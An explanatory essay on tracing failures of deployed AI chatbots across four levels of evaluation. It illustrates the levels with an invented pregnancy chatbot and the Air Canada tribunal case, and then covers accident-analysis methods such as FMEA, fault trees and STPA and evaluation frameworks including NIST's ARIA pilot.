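# Tracing failures in deployed AI chatbots and assistants across levels of evaluation

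## The four levels of evaluation and what it means to trace a failure

An AI chatbot or assistant can fail because its answers are bad. It can also fail when its answers are good, because people stop using it, misunderstand it or cannot act on its advice. Evaluators therefore study four levels: the AI system's outputs; use of the product; users' thoughts, feelings and behaviour; and real-world outcomes. Tracing a failure means working back from where somebody noticed it to the conditions that produced it, which may be at any of these levels.

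In an invented case, a health charity runs a pregnancy advice chatbot in a rural district, and the hospital's register shows that users with danger signs often arrive too late. One user, seven months pregnant, told the chatbot she had a severe headache and blurred vision, which together can indicate pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. She reached the hospital two days later. The chatbot may have told her that headaches are normal in pregnancy. It may have begun with six questions, and she gave up after the third. She may have received a correct warning but taken "urgent" to mean "before my next check-up". Or she may have understood the warning, but the hospital was four hours away and she had no transport until market day. The register entry would be the same in every case. Better medical instructions for the chatbot would help if its answer was wrong, but not if she had no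 transport.

### Two partial views

Specialists tend to see only part of such a case. *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, a Center for Global Development post by Tim Ohlenburg and Rikin Gandhi, describes two examples. A technical lead might consider evaluation finished once the model performs well, the safeguards are in place and the product has shipped. An economist might consider it finished once an impact evaluation, which compares people who had the product with similar people who did not, shows progress on the outcome. The two professions also use the word differently, according to The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*. Engineers mean a quick test of a model against a benchmark, while development economists mean a painstaking study such as a randomised trial.

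In the pregnancy case, the technical lead could catch the answer that calls a dangerous headache normal, but test questions would not reveal the state of the roads. The economist could establish that women with the chatbot arrive no earlier than women without it, and still not know whether to rewrite the warning, shorten the conversation or hire a driver. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* points out that rigorous impact evaluations take months or years. By the time the result arrives, the charity may have replaced the version under study.

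*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, put both kinds of evaluation into one sequence in April 2025 and added two levels between them. Other researchers had been dividing AI evaluation into layers since 2023. The sequence was based on observations of nonprofits building AI products, so the Center for Global Development brought 30 experts to London that December to test it. One of their worries, according to the center's *The London Convening*, was tunnel vision, in which a specialist becomes expert at tracking one measure and loses sight of the rest. Their remedy was a theory of change, a written account of how the product's outputs should lead, step by step, to the outcome.

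### The four levels

The questions and owners in the table follow the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which resulted from that work. Some of the measures and timings come from an earlier version by The Agency Fund (2025), which funds nonprofits that build such products.

| Level | Question | Typical measures | Speed of evidence | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
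| 1. Outputs of the AI system | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Accuracy, relevance, empathy, rate of unsafe answers | Cheap automatic scores at every change of code; costlier ones nightly, weekly or before a release | AI engineers, with experts in the subject |
| 2. Use of the product | Does the product engage and retain users? | First use, return visits, length of conversations, points where people stop | Usage records build up continuously | Product managers, with data scientists |
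| 3. Users' thoughts, feelings and behaviour | Does the product change them in the direction of the intended outcome? | Short surveys, interviews, tests of knowledge, reported actions | Faster and cheaper than an impact evaluation | User researchers and behavioural scientists |
| 4. Real-world outcomes | Does the product improve health, learning or income? | Illness, test results or earnings, against a group without the product | Months or years | Economists and policy researchers, ideally from outside the organisation |

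In the pregnant woman's case, Level 3 (behaviour) covers deciding to go to hospital and setting out. Level 4 (outcomes) covers whether she arrives in time and her and her child's health afterwards.

The wording of Level 2 has changed from whether people use the product as intended, in Abrol and colleagues' version, to whether it engages and retains them, in the 2026 playbook. The difference matters in an emergency. A woman who reads a warning, closes the chat and leaves for the hospital has used the product as intended, but an engagement measure would record a short session.

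Evaluation costs rise steeply towards Level 4, where an impact evaluation often costs millions of dollars. The Agency Fund advises teams to wait until the evidence at the other three levels is strong before starting one. This is sensible budgeting, but a team may then run a product for a long time before anyone checks its effect on people's lives.

### The parts of an AI system

Level 1 evaluates the whole AI system, which includes the model, its instructions, retrieved data, tools, filters and serving software. The playbook's name for this level, "model evaluation", is therefore slightly misleading. Five parts matter most for finding faults in a chatbot, and each can fail while the others work.

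- **Input processing** prepares the user's message, for instance by turning speech into text or translating it. A poor translation could turn "blurred vision" into "tired eyes".
- **Instructions**, or the prompt, set out the model's task and limits. They might omit any rule for handing an emergency to a nurse.
- **Retrieved data** are passages that the software looks up and adds to the model's input. The search could find a page on ordinary headaches and miss the page on danger signs.
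- **The model** writes the answer, and may ignore a correct passage in front of it.
- **Output checks** inspect the answer, and may block or translate it before the user sees it. An overcautious filter could delete the warning.

The Agency Fund's example is an adviser for farmers in Senegal who speak Pulaar. The software handles a question in seven steps, only one of which writes the advice. It screens the question for malicious intent, translates it into English, retrieves relevant content, retrieves information about the farmer, generates an answer, checks that the answer rests on the retrieved content, and translates the answer into Pulaar.

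*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a real counterpart to the invented chatbot, built for women in India who write in English, Hindi and Assamese. A triage step responds to apparent emergencies with a warning that experts wrote in advance. For most other questions, the software retrieves passages from health guidelines, and the model GPT-4-Turbo uses them to write an answer. The team tested the triage on 150 questions, 90 of which described emergencies. It missed 12 of the 90 (13.3%), even though the team also counted an emergency as caught if the model flagged it while generating an answer. Ten of the 12 called for same-day care and two for immediate care. A woman asking one of these questions might get an explanation with no false statements when she needed to be told to seek care. Jha and colleagues think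 that unsafe outcomes often come from wrongly choosing between explaining and escalating, more than from false medical facts.

Adding triage worsened the score for answering in the user's language from 1.24 to 1.31, on a scale where 1 is best and 3 is worst. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the ready-made warnings, which existed only in English. A Hindi speaker in an emergency could therefore get a correct warning that she could not read, and retraining the model would not help her because the model did not write the warning. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the final system sent only 17 ready-made messages on the team's 781 real questions. Even if every one had dropped from the best score to the worst, the average would have worsened by about 0.04, less than the observed 0.07. Something else contributed, unless the version that the team scored sent such messages more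 often.

To find the faulty part, engineers test components separately and read the execution record, the stored sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls from one run. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives leaked private data as an example. Recording only that "the model failed" would not show what to fix. If the leak happens while the system is using a tool, the safeguards on the tool need work; if it happens in the final answer, the output filter may need fixing.

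### Where a failure appears, where it starts and where a control acts

The cause of a failure often lies elsewhere than the level where somebody sees it, and the best place to act may be different from both. In the invented case, the charity sees the failure at Level 4, in the hospital register. One cause may be a Level 1 warning that the woman could not read. Another may be the road, which belongs to none of the levels. The charity might respond by having a nurse phone every woman the chatbot sends a warning to. That call is a control, meaning any change that aims to prevent, detect or limit a failure. It doesn't fix the warning or the road, but the nurse can explain the danger in Hindi and arrange a lift.

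FarmerChat, an advice service for smallholder farmers built by Gandhi's organisation Digital Green, is a real example. Mobile data charges seem to have kept poorer farmers from using it more. The Center for Global Development reports that queries rose 31 percent when the charges were waived in one partnership with a phone company, though this is an association and not a controlled result. The shortfall in use appeared at Level 2, but its likely cause was a tariff, so the remedy was a commercial agreement, and improving the model would not have helped.

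Failures usually have several causes, so investigators call a condition a contributing cause if removing it would have prevented the failure or made it less likely or less severe. They test each condition by asking what would have happened without it. Here, they would ask whether the woman would have arrived sooner if the road had been the same but the warning had been in Hindi, and whether she would have arrived sooner if the warning had still been in English but an ambulance had been at the door. If the answer to both is yes, both conditions contributed, and the charity can start with whichever it can change.

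Researchers on maternal deaths were separating such causes long before chatbots. Thaddeus and Maine's model, which *Maternal mortality in the rural Gambia* applies, distinguishes delays in deciding to seek care, in reaching it and in receiving adequate treatment on arrival. Distance to the facility can also influence the decision to go. This makes it hard for anyone evaluating a chatbot through a survey of behaviour to distinguish a woman who stays at home because the hospital is four hours away from one who misread the warning.

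Some failures originate with people who never open the app. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* gives the example of a tool that helps midwives identify high-risk pregnancies. The midwives may use it well and refer more women, but the referral hospital may have no capacity for them. An impact evaluation would then find no benefit, and tests at Levels 1 to 3 would not show why. IDinsight recommends a process evaluation, which checks whether everyone the plan depends on, including drivers and hospital staff, did what it required.

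### Tracing downward and upward

A downward trace starts from a bad outcome. For each woman who arrived late, the charity would ask in turn whether she had tried to come earlier, whether she had understood that she was in danger, whether a warning had reached her, and whether that warning was correct. If the warning was wrong, the charity can use the execution record to find which part of the system produced the error. At each step, the investigator needs rival explanations to test. For example, when use drops off after sign-up, The Agency Fund suggests asking whether people see no value in the product, feel overwhelmed or mistrust the AI, because each explanation leads to a different prediction that a team can check.

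A trial in Kenya shows how far researchers can trace a failure using survey data. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports on PROMPTS, a text-message service with a helpdesk whose software sorts questions by urgency and answers most of them automatically. The trial ran in 2021 and 2022, and nothing indicates that the service used generative AI. The researchers recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities and offered the service at half of the facilities. Women at those facilities scored slightly higher on knowledge, by 0.08 standard deviations. The trial found no significant effect on seeking care in response to danger signs, but the confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.08, so a small benefit remains possible.

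Knowledge of danger signs during pregnancy improved by 3.6 percentage points, but knowledge of danger signs after birth and in newborns did not measurably improve. The measure of care-seeking covered all three. Part of the failure to seek care may therefore have come from women not knowing the danger signs, rather than from knowing them and not acting, or from lacking transport. The trial cannot settle this. It relied on what women reported by phone, and it was too small to detect effects on health.

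An upward trace starts from a bad output and estimates its likely consequences by considering how many users received it, whether they would believe it and act on it, and whether a nurse or a relative would correct it in time. Jha and colleagues had clinicians do a short version of this for 59 answers, rating both correctness and the worst plausible harm if the user followed the answer as it stood. Two answers had serious errors; one treated slow growth of the fetus as potentially normal without stressing the need for an examination. The clinicians rated none of the 59 a serious safety problem, but with so few answers, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The ratings also depend on the assumption that users do what the answer recommends, which would have to be tested with data from Levels 2 and 3.

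Anyone tracing a failure upward also has to confirm that the output was bad. Jha and colleagues used a second language model as a judge, and early versions agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. Among other errors, the judge marked advice as wrong when it followed India's own guidelines, so an engineer who trusted those marks would have tried to fix correct answers.

### Proxies, A/B tests and rollbacks

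Teams cannot wait a year for each result, so they rely on proxies, which are quick measures used in place of outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. The charity might count how many women tap the hospital's phone number after a warning. That count is useful only if it predicts whether women arrive in time. IDinsight advises teams to check such links during an impact evaluation, when they have data on both the proxy and the real outcome. Some proxies are also ambiguous. FarmerChat users who engaged with its visual stories had longer sessions on average, which could reflect interest or confusion.

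An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. For example, half of the charity's users might see the current warning and half a version that names the nearest hospital. Because assignment is random, other differences between the women should even out, so a clear gap in the results suggests the wording made the difference. Both groups have the chatbot, so the test cannot show whether having it is better than not having it. And if the test uses a weak proxy such as taps, the version that scores higher may not get anyone to hospital sooner.

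A rollback returns a product to an earlier version after a change causes trouble. If the charity shortens its warnings and late arrivals rise in the following weeks, it can restore the old text at once and look for the exact fault afterwards. This requires a record of what it changed and when, including changes to instructions and retrieved data. Even then, the old behaviour may not return, because suppliers constantly refine most commercial models, as Abrol and colleagues note, and last month's instructions can produce different answers on this month's model.

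## Before 2023: methods taken from accident investigation

Engineers in aviation, weapons and nuclear power had spent decades tracing the causes of accidents in machines and organisations before anyone needed to do the same for chatbots. Their methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. Some start with a faulty part and work up towards the harm, others start with the harm and work down, and others map the people and organisations that should have prevented it. By 2022, researchers were asking whether these methods would also work on machine learning.

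### Up from a part, down from an event

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in use since the 1940s, works upward from a product's parts. For each part, the analyst records what it should do, how it could fail, what might cause the failure, what effects would follow and how someone would notice. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes how the analyst then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it. The analyst multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and the team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

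In the invented pregnancy chatbot, the translation step might turn "blurred vision" into "tired eyes". The charity's engineers could give this error 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, because a reviewer who sees only the English text would miss it. The product is 216, while a slow reply with marks of 3, 8 and 2 scores 48, so the engineers would address the translation first. The product can also mislead, because a failure that could kill but is rare and easy to spot scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a trivial one with marks of 2, 5 and 4. A careful team therefore looks at every failure with a high severity mark, whatever its product.

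Because FMEA takes one part at a time, it is weak on failures that need two conditions at once. Fault trees handle these better. Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The analyst puts the accident at the top and asks which conditions could have produced it. An OR gate means that any one of the conditions below is enough; an AND gate means that all of them must hold. The charity's tree might look like this:

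- A woman with danger signs arrives too late, because of any one of these (OR):
  - No warning that she could read reached her, for either of these reasons (OR):
    - the triage step missed the emergency AND the model did not flag it while answering
    - the warning was in English AND she reads only Hindi
  - She read a warning and did not act on it
  - She had no transport

The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of conditions that are enough to cause the accident, called minimal cut sets. Two of the sets here contain a pair of conditions, so removing either condition blocks that route. The lack of transport is a set by itself, so it alone is enough to cause a late arrival. The method handles human behaviour less well, because each condition in the tree must either hold or not. A woman who half believes a warning and decides to wait until morning is hard to represent this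 way.

### Layers of defence and layers of organisation

An AND gate describes a layered defence, in which one safeguard catches what another misses. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the person closest to the event, while others are conditions that designers and managers left in place long before.

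How much safety an extra slice adds depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the others. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates the benefit for a person working with an AI checker, assuming that their misses are independent. If the person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 60%, both miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. But if the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the pair still misses 20%, the same as the person working alone. In the charity's case, a nurse and the triage software might both overlook a woman who plays down her symptoms as "a bit of a headache".

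Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who studied American military aviation accidents, turned Reason's picture into a checklist called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Its four levels, which are separate from the four levels of evaluation, are unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Suppose the charity's nurse commits an unsafe act by failing to phone a woman whom the chatbot has warned. The investigator then works up through the other levels and finds that the nurse had 200 calls to make that day, no supervisor was checking for missed calls, and the charity had budgeted for one nurse.

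HFACS covers only causes within the organisation. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a hierarchy that runs from the work itself through staff, managers and the company to regulators and government. Rules and budgets pass down the hierarchy and reports pass up, so people at one level can make a poor decision because they have a false picture of what is happening below. An AcciMap is a diagram of one accident on this hierarchy, with arrows from each decision or condition to whatever it influenced. The charity's AcciMap might have the health ministry's ambulance budget near the top, the decision to launch before translating the warnings in the middle, and the woman's late departure at the bottom. An AcciMap can represent a single accident more faithfully than HFACS, but it lacks the fixed categories that let investigators count causes across hundreds of accidents, so comparing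 accidents is harder.

### Accidents in which no part breaks

FMEA and fault trees are mostly used to find something that failed. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a model in which safety depends on how people, software and organisations control one another, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The Indian maternal health chatbot's English-only warnings are an example, because the triage could work as intended and still leave a woman uninformed.

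*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains the vocabulary. A controller is a person, organisation or program that acts on something else through control actions and learns the result through feedback. Its process model is its picture of the situation. The charity's nurse is a controller, her phone call is a control action, and the woman's replies are feedback. If the nurse wrongly believes that the woman has already left for hospital, she may not call, even though nothing is wrong with the nurse, the phone or the software.

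Leveson's model comes with two procedures. The first, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is used before an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the steps. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. Next, the analyst checks every control action for four ways it could be unsafe: nobody takes it, taking it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough. For "send the emergency warning", the software might send nothing, send so many false alarms that women stop reading them, or send the warning only after six questions. The fourth way hardly applies to a single message. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

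Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the counterpart to STPA for use after an accident. Mylius notes that CAST uses the same kind of control structure, so a company that has already done an STPA can start investigating quickly. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

### CAST applied to Air Canada's chatbot

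On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket on 16 November, both at the ordinary price, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

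The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) does not bind American courts, as a commentary on Mondaq points out. Its facts are useful to an investigator, but an important one is missing, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. It is unlikely to have been a large language model, since the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have typed the wrong answer into a script.

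A CAST investigation begins by identifying the loss and the hazard, which is a condition that could lead to such losses. Here the loss was money that a customer paid expecting a partial refund. The hazard was that one of the airline's channels was giving customers a refund rule that its refund staff would not apply. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that every channel must give the rule the refund staff apply.

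The investigator then draws the control structure and considers each controller in turn. The tribunal's decision identifies the chatbot, a web page, a telephone representative and the staff who dealt with the refund. Somebody must also have been responsible for the fare policy and the chatbot's content, but the decision doesn't identify them, so their row in the table is inferred.

| Controller or channel | Responsibility | Information available | How control fell short | Not in the public record |
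|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Give the refund rule correctly | Unknown | Allowed claims after travel, against the policy | Type of software; source of the wrong answer; whether it had once been correct |
| "Bereavement travel" web page | Give the full policy | The correct rule | The chatbot linked to it, but customers had no reason to check one against the other | Whether Moffatt opened it |
| Telephone representative | Answer questions about fares | Moffatt asked on 11 November what the discount might be | Quoted about $380 a flight; no evidence that the representative mentioned when to claim | Whether Moffatt mentioned the chatbot; whether the call came before the first purchase |
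| Refund staff | Apply the policy and report faults | An application on 17 November; a screenshot of the chatbot's answer by 5 February | Admitted "misleading words" on 8 February, but the refund dispute continued | Whether other customers had complained; whether anyone corrected the chatbot |
| Managers of the policy and the chatbot | Keep the two consistent | Unknown | The two differed on 11 November | Who they were; what they tested; how many customers got the same answer |

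CAST investigators also ask why each action made sense to the person who took it. Moffatt bought a ticket relying on the chatbot, which the tribunal found reasonable because a customer had no way to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The representative's conduct is harder to judge. Moffatt asked about the size of the discount and got an answer. If nobody had told the representative about the chatbot's error, there was no obvious reason to mention the deadline. But one sentence about it could have saved Moffatt the cost of the return ticket, bought five days later, and perhaps of the first ticket too.

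The decision also does not settle how the airline applied its refund rule to a flight that had not yet left. The web page ruled out requests once travel was complete, but Moffatt first applied on 17 November, the day before the return flight. An investigator would ask the refund staff, the telephone representatives and the policy's owners separately how they read the rule. If they disagreed, correcting the chatbot's wording would not have been enough.

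The faulty answer was at Level 1 of the four levels of evaluation, and the loss appeared at Level 4. Nothing visibly went wrong at Levels 2 and 3. Moffatt used the chatbot for its purpose, understood the answer and acted on it. Usage data might even have counted the conversation as a success, because it preceded a sale. The airline's best signal of the failure was a complaint. On 8 February 2023 its representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the decision does not show whether the airline did so.

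The investigation ends with recommendations, each addressed to somebody who could carry it out:

- The airline's managers should name one owner for the bereavement rule, who compares the chatbot's answer with the policy whenever either changes.
- Telephone representatives should explain when to claim whenever they quote a bereavement fare.
- Refund staff should have the authority to honour wrong advice that a customer can document, and should report it to the chatbot's owner the same day.
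- The chatbot's owner should search stored conversations for other customers who received the same answer. The Mondaq commentary also raises the need to find out whether an error affected other users.

All four would help regardless of what kind of software the chatbot was, whereas retraining a model would not have helped if the answer came from a script.

### The dispute over root causes

The chatbot's wrong answer had causes of its own, so it was not the root cause. Perhaps the text was out of date because nobody had compared it with the policy. That may have been because nobody was responsible for both, which may in turn have been because managers had other priorities. Rasmussen argued that such a chain has no natural end. Investigators follow a stop rule, usually without stating it, and end the search when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix or when the evidence runs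 out. The tribunal stopped at Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care because that was enough to decide a negligence claim. An engineer would have to go further, because "take more care" doesn't identify a specific change to make.

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel found a similar problem in accident investigation manuals, which they called "what you look for is what you find". A manual built around human error leads investigators to find human errors. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who wrote about failures in complex systems, went further and rejected the idea of a root cause. He argued that these accidents need several contributors, none sufficient alone, and that singling one out mostly satisfies a wish to assign blame.

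The Air Canada case supports Cook's point. The loss required a wrong answer, no correction before the purchase and a refusal to honour the advice afterwards. In a fault tree these would be inputs to an AND gate, so removing any one of them would have prevented the loss. As late as February 2023, the airline could have prevented it by paying the refund, without changing the chatbot.

Investigators don't need to find the one true cause. They can choose a contributing cause because there is a good safeguard against it, but this gives each investigator a reason to favour causes they can easily address. An engineer may propose a new test and a lawyer a disclaimer, and neither may ask why nobody was responsible for the policy. Investigators can limit this bias by recording where they stopped and whether they did so because they lacked evidence, lacked authority or had found an adequate remedy.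 The choice now matters to regulators too, because the European Commission's template for reporting serious AI incidents includes a question about the likely cause, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

### Trials on machine learning

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The participants welcomed the structure that both methods would bring, but doubted that anyone could list the separate functions of a large model, as FMEA requires, or analyse a general-purpose model without knowing its use. The second objection mostly doesn't apply to an airline's customer service chatbot, because its purpose is clear. One product manager thought the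 methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The participants gave these first impressions after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

The same group then tried both methods on a tool that generates images from text. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed a problem in which the staff responsible for ethical standards send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. FMEA missed this because it examined only the steps of filtering the data, which do not include communication between teams.

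The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better, because one person led both analyses and ideas could pass from one to the other. Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Their 2024 study applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators. They concluded that STPA's main steps work for AI but need adapting to opaque models and complex outputs. They chose cases in which they could work closely with the developers, which gave them a considerable advantage over an outsider trying to reconstruct the Air Canada failure from a tribunal's decision.

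In a more controlled comparison on conventional software, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students use fault trees, FMEA and STPA to analyze anti-lock brakes, train doors and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. STPA produced a larger number of distinct safety requirements but took longer. The experiment didn't test whether those requirements would prevent accidents, and experienced analysts may use the methods differently from students.

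In 2024, Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from reports of AI incidents and arrange them in fault trees, according to Sidhu and colleagues, who also mention a later framework for AI agents that draws on human-factors methods. Public reports often lack the most important facts. Given the Air Canada decision, a language model could suggest an outdated script or a faulty search, but the decision contains nothing to show which was right. Mylius's 2025 study found that STPA could identify causes of failure in advanced AI systems that less structured analysis may miss. He also reports a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The small amount of work required is encouraging, but the estimate was made in hindsight and the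 pilot did not concern chatbots.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same results. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, they had language models from five vendors carry out STPA. The models produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but their agreement was hard to measure. An early version of their tool compared labels and reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. Comparing shared words helped, but the match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when comparing meanings.

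The length of such a list depends heavily on the control structure. Tetteh and colleagues' tool lets the model draw that structure freely, then requires it to check every control action for all four kinds of unsafe action. If the model omits a controller, that controller's mistakes are left out of the analysis. A human analyst of the Air Canada case could make the same error by drawing the chatbot, the web page and the refund staff but forgetting the telephone representative.

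## 2023 to 2024: evaluation is divided into layers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers already had many ways to test what a language model writes. They commonly asked the model a fixed set of questions and scored its answers, which worked reasonably well while researchers chose the questions. These scores did not capture how the public used the model. People asked whatever they liked, came back the next day and decided for themselves whether to believe the answers.

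*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) identifies three weaknesses in the evaluations of the time: they were static, assumed one universal user, and often measured the harm in question poorly. A test of single answers can catch an insult, but it misses harm that builds up over many conversations. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), an AI system that completes a task can do at least that much, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to another context. A model that does well on obstetrics exam questions may still miss a danger sign in a hurried, misspelt message.

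### One false answer in three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) drew on Leveson's approach to safety and divided evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system's outputs and technical components, such as training data. The human interaction layer covers how people use the system and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

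Their main example is misinformation. Suppose a chatbot tells voters that polls close at 6 pm when they close at 8 pm. At the capability layer, evaluators would measure how often the chatbot makes such errors. At the human interaction layer, they would study whether voters believe the answer, which may depend on who the voters are and how the product presents it. At the systemic layer, they would ask whether turnout fell or people lost trust in election information, which depends partly on whether a trusted authority corrected the error. A chatbot that makes more errors could do less harm than a more accurate one if its users check its answers.

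Few evaluators looked beyond the first layer, capability. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations it surveyed concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. This first survey relied on evaluations that its authors and reviewers already knew of. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues searched academic databases and company documents systematically. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found that most examined outputs in isolation.

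These figures count only published evaluations, and the later review covers only those in English. They leave out whatever companies learned privately from their usage records, and they don't show how often anyone ran each evaluation. But the imbalance is large, and the division of work may help explain it. Weidinger and Isaac think model developers are best placed to evaluate capability, companies that build applications to evaluate human interaction, and outside bodies to evaluate systemic impact. A model developer can therefore finish its own tests and release the model before anyone starts on the other two layers.

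### Whether safety belongs to the model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached, which an honest manager could also write. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences at the point of attack, such as software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious addresses.

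The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, the problem they wrote it to address. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it. They also put people's overreliance on faulty medical or legal advice outside the essay's scope, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. If a pregnancy chatbot calls a severe headache with blurred vision normal, the error is in the answer itself.

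Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. The best argument for working on the model is that some of its dispositions carry over into every product that uses it. Suppose an airline, a bank and a health charity all use one model that tends to invent telephone numbers. Each could build its own filter, but the supplier could reduce the tendency once, and all three would benefit when they adopted the new version. A bad change would reach all three in the same way.

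Engineers can run the same model in a different product, or a different model in the same product, to find out which kind of fault they have. If the invented numbers appear with the same model in both products, the supplier should probably fix them. If they persist with a different model, the cause is more likely to be in the instructions, the retrieved data or the filters. This test is not conclusive, because two models can share a weakness.

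In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI to accompany its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It describes where a risk arises in four ways:

- **Stage:** design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning.
- **Scope:** a model or system, a particular application, or the wider ecosystem, as when many organisations rely on one model and their failures coincide.
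- **Source:** the model's design, training or operation, its inputs or outputs, or human behaviour.
- **Time scale:** sudden or gradual.

The profile adds that a risk in a model may need a different remedy from a risk in one use of it. This allows for both sides of the argument. The invented telephone numbers come from the model and spread across the ecosystem, while a phishing email comes from human behaviour and matters at the point of use. A fault can also enter at one stage and do harm at another, as may have happened with Air Canada's chatbot.

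### NIST's ARIA pilot

Two months before the profile, NIST had launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to test the same product by three methods. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) calls these methods "levels", but they do not correspond to the four levels of evaluation. In model testing, a script sends the application prepared questions to confirm that it can do what its makers claim. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task, in what a NIST design document calls ["pseudo-real world conditions"].

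*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. An assistant that must not reveal the ending of a television series represented systems that hold private or dangerous information. A meal planner that must respect a user's diet represented personalised services, and a travel planner represented systems that confidently state falsehoods. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), any adult living in the United States could enrol in the qualifying round for red teamers.

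Seven trained annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher means riskier, and combined them into one score for each way of testing. The overall score was the highest of the three. NIST (2025) published results for three of the applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
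|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scores are more useful for comparisons within each row than for ranking the applications, because each application used a different model for a different task. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Branching Out* that the scores do not account for measurement uncertainty, and these results came from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Model testing gave the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the meal planner, so on this small sample it was a poor guide to what happened when people used the product.

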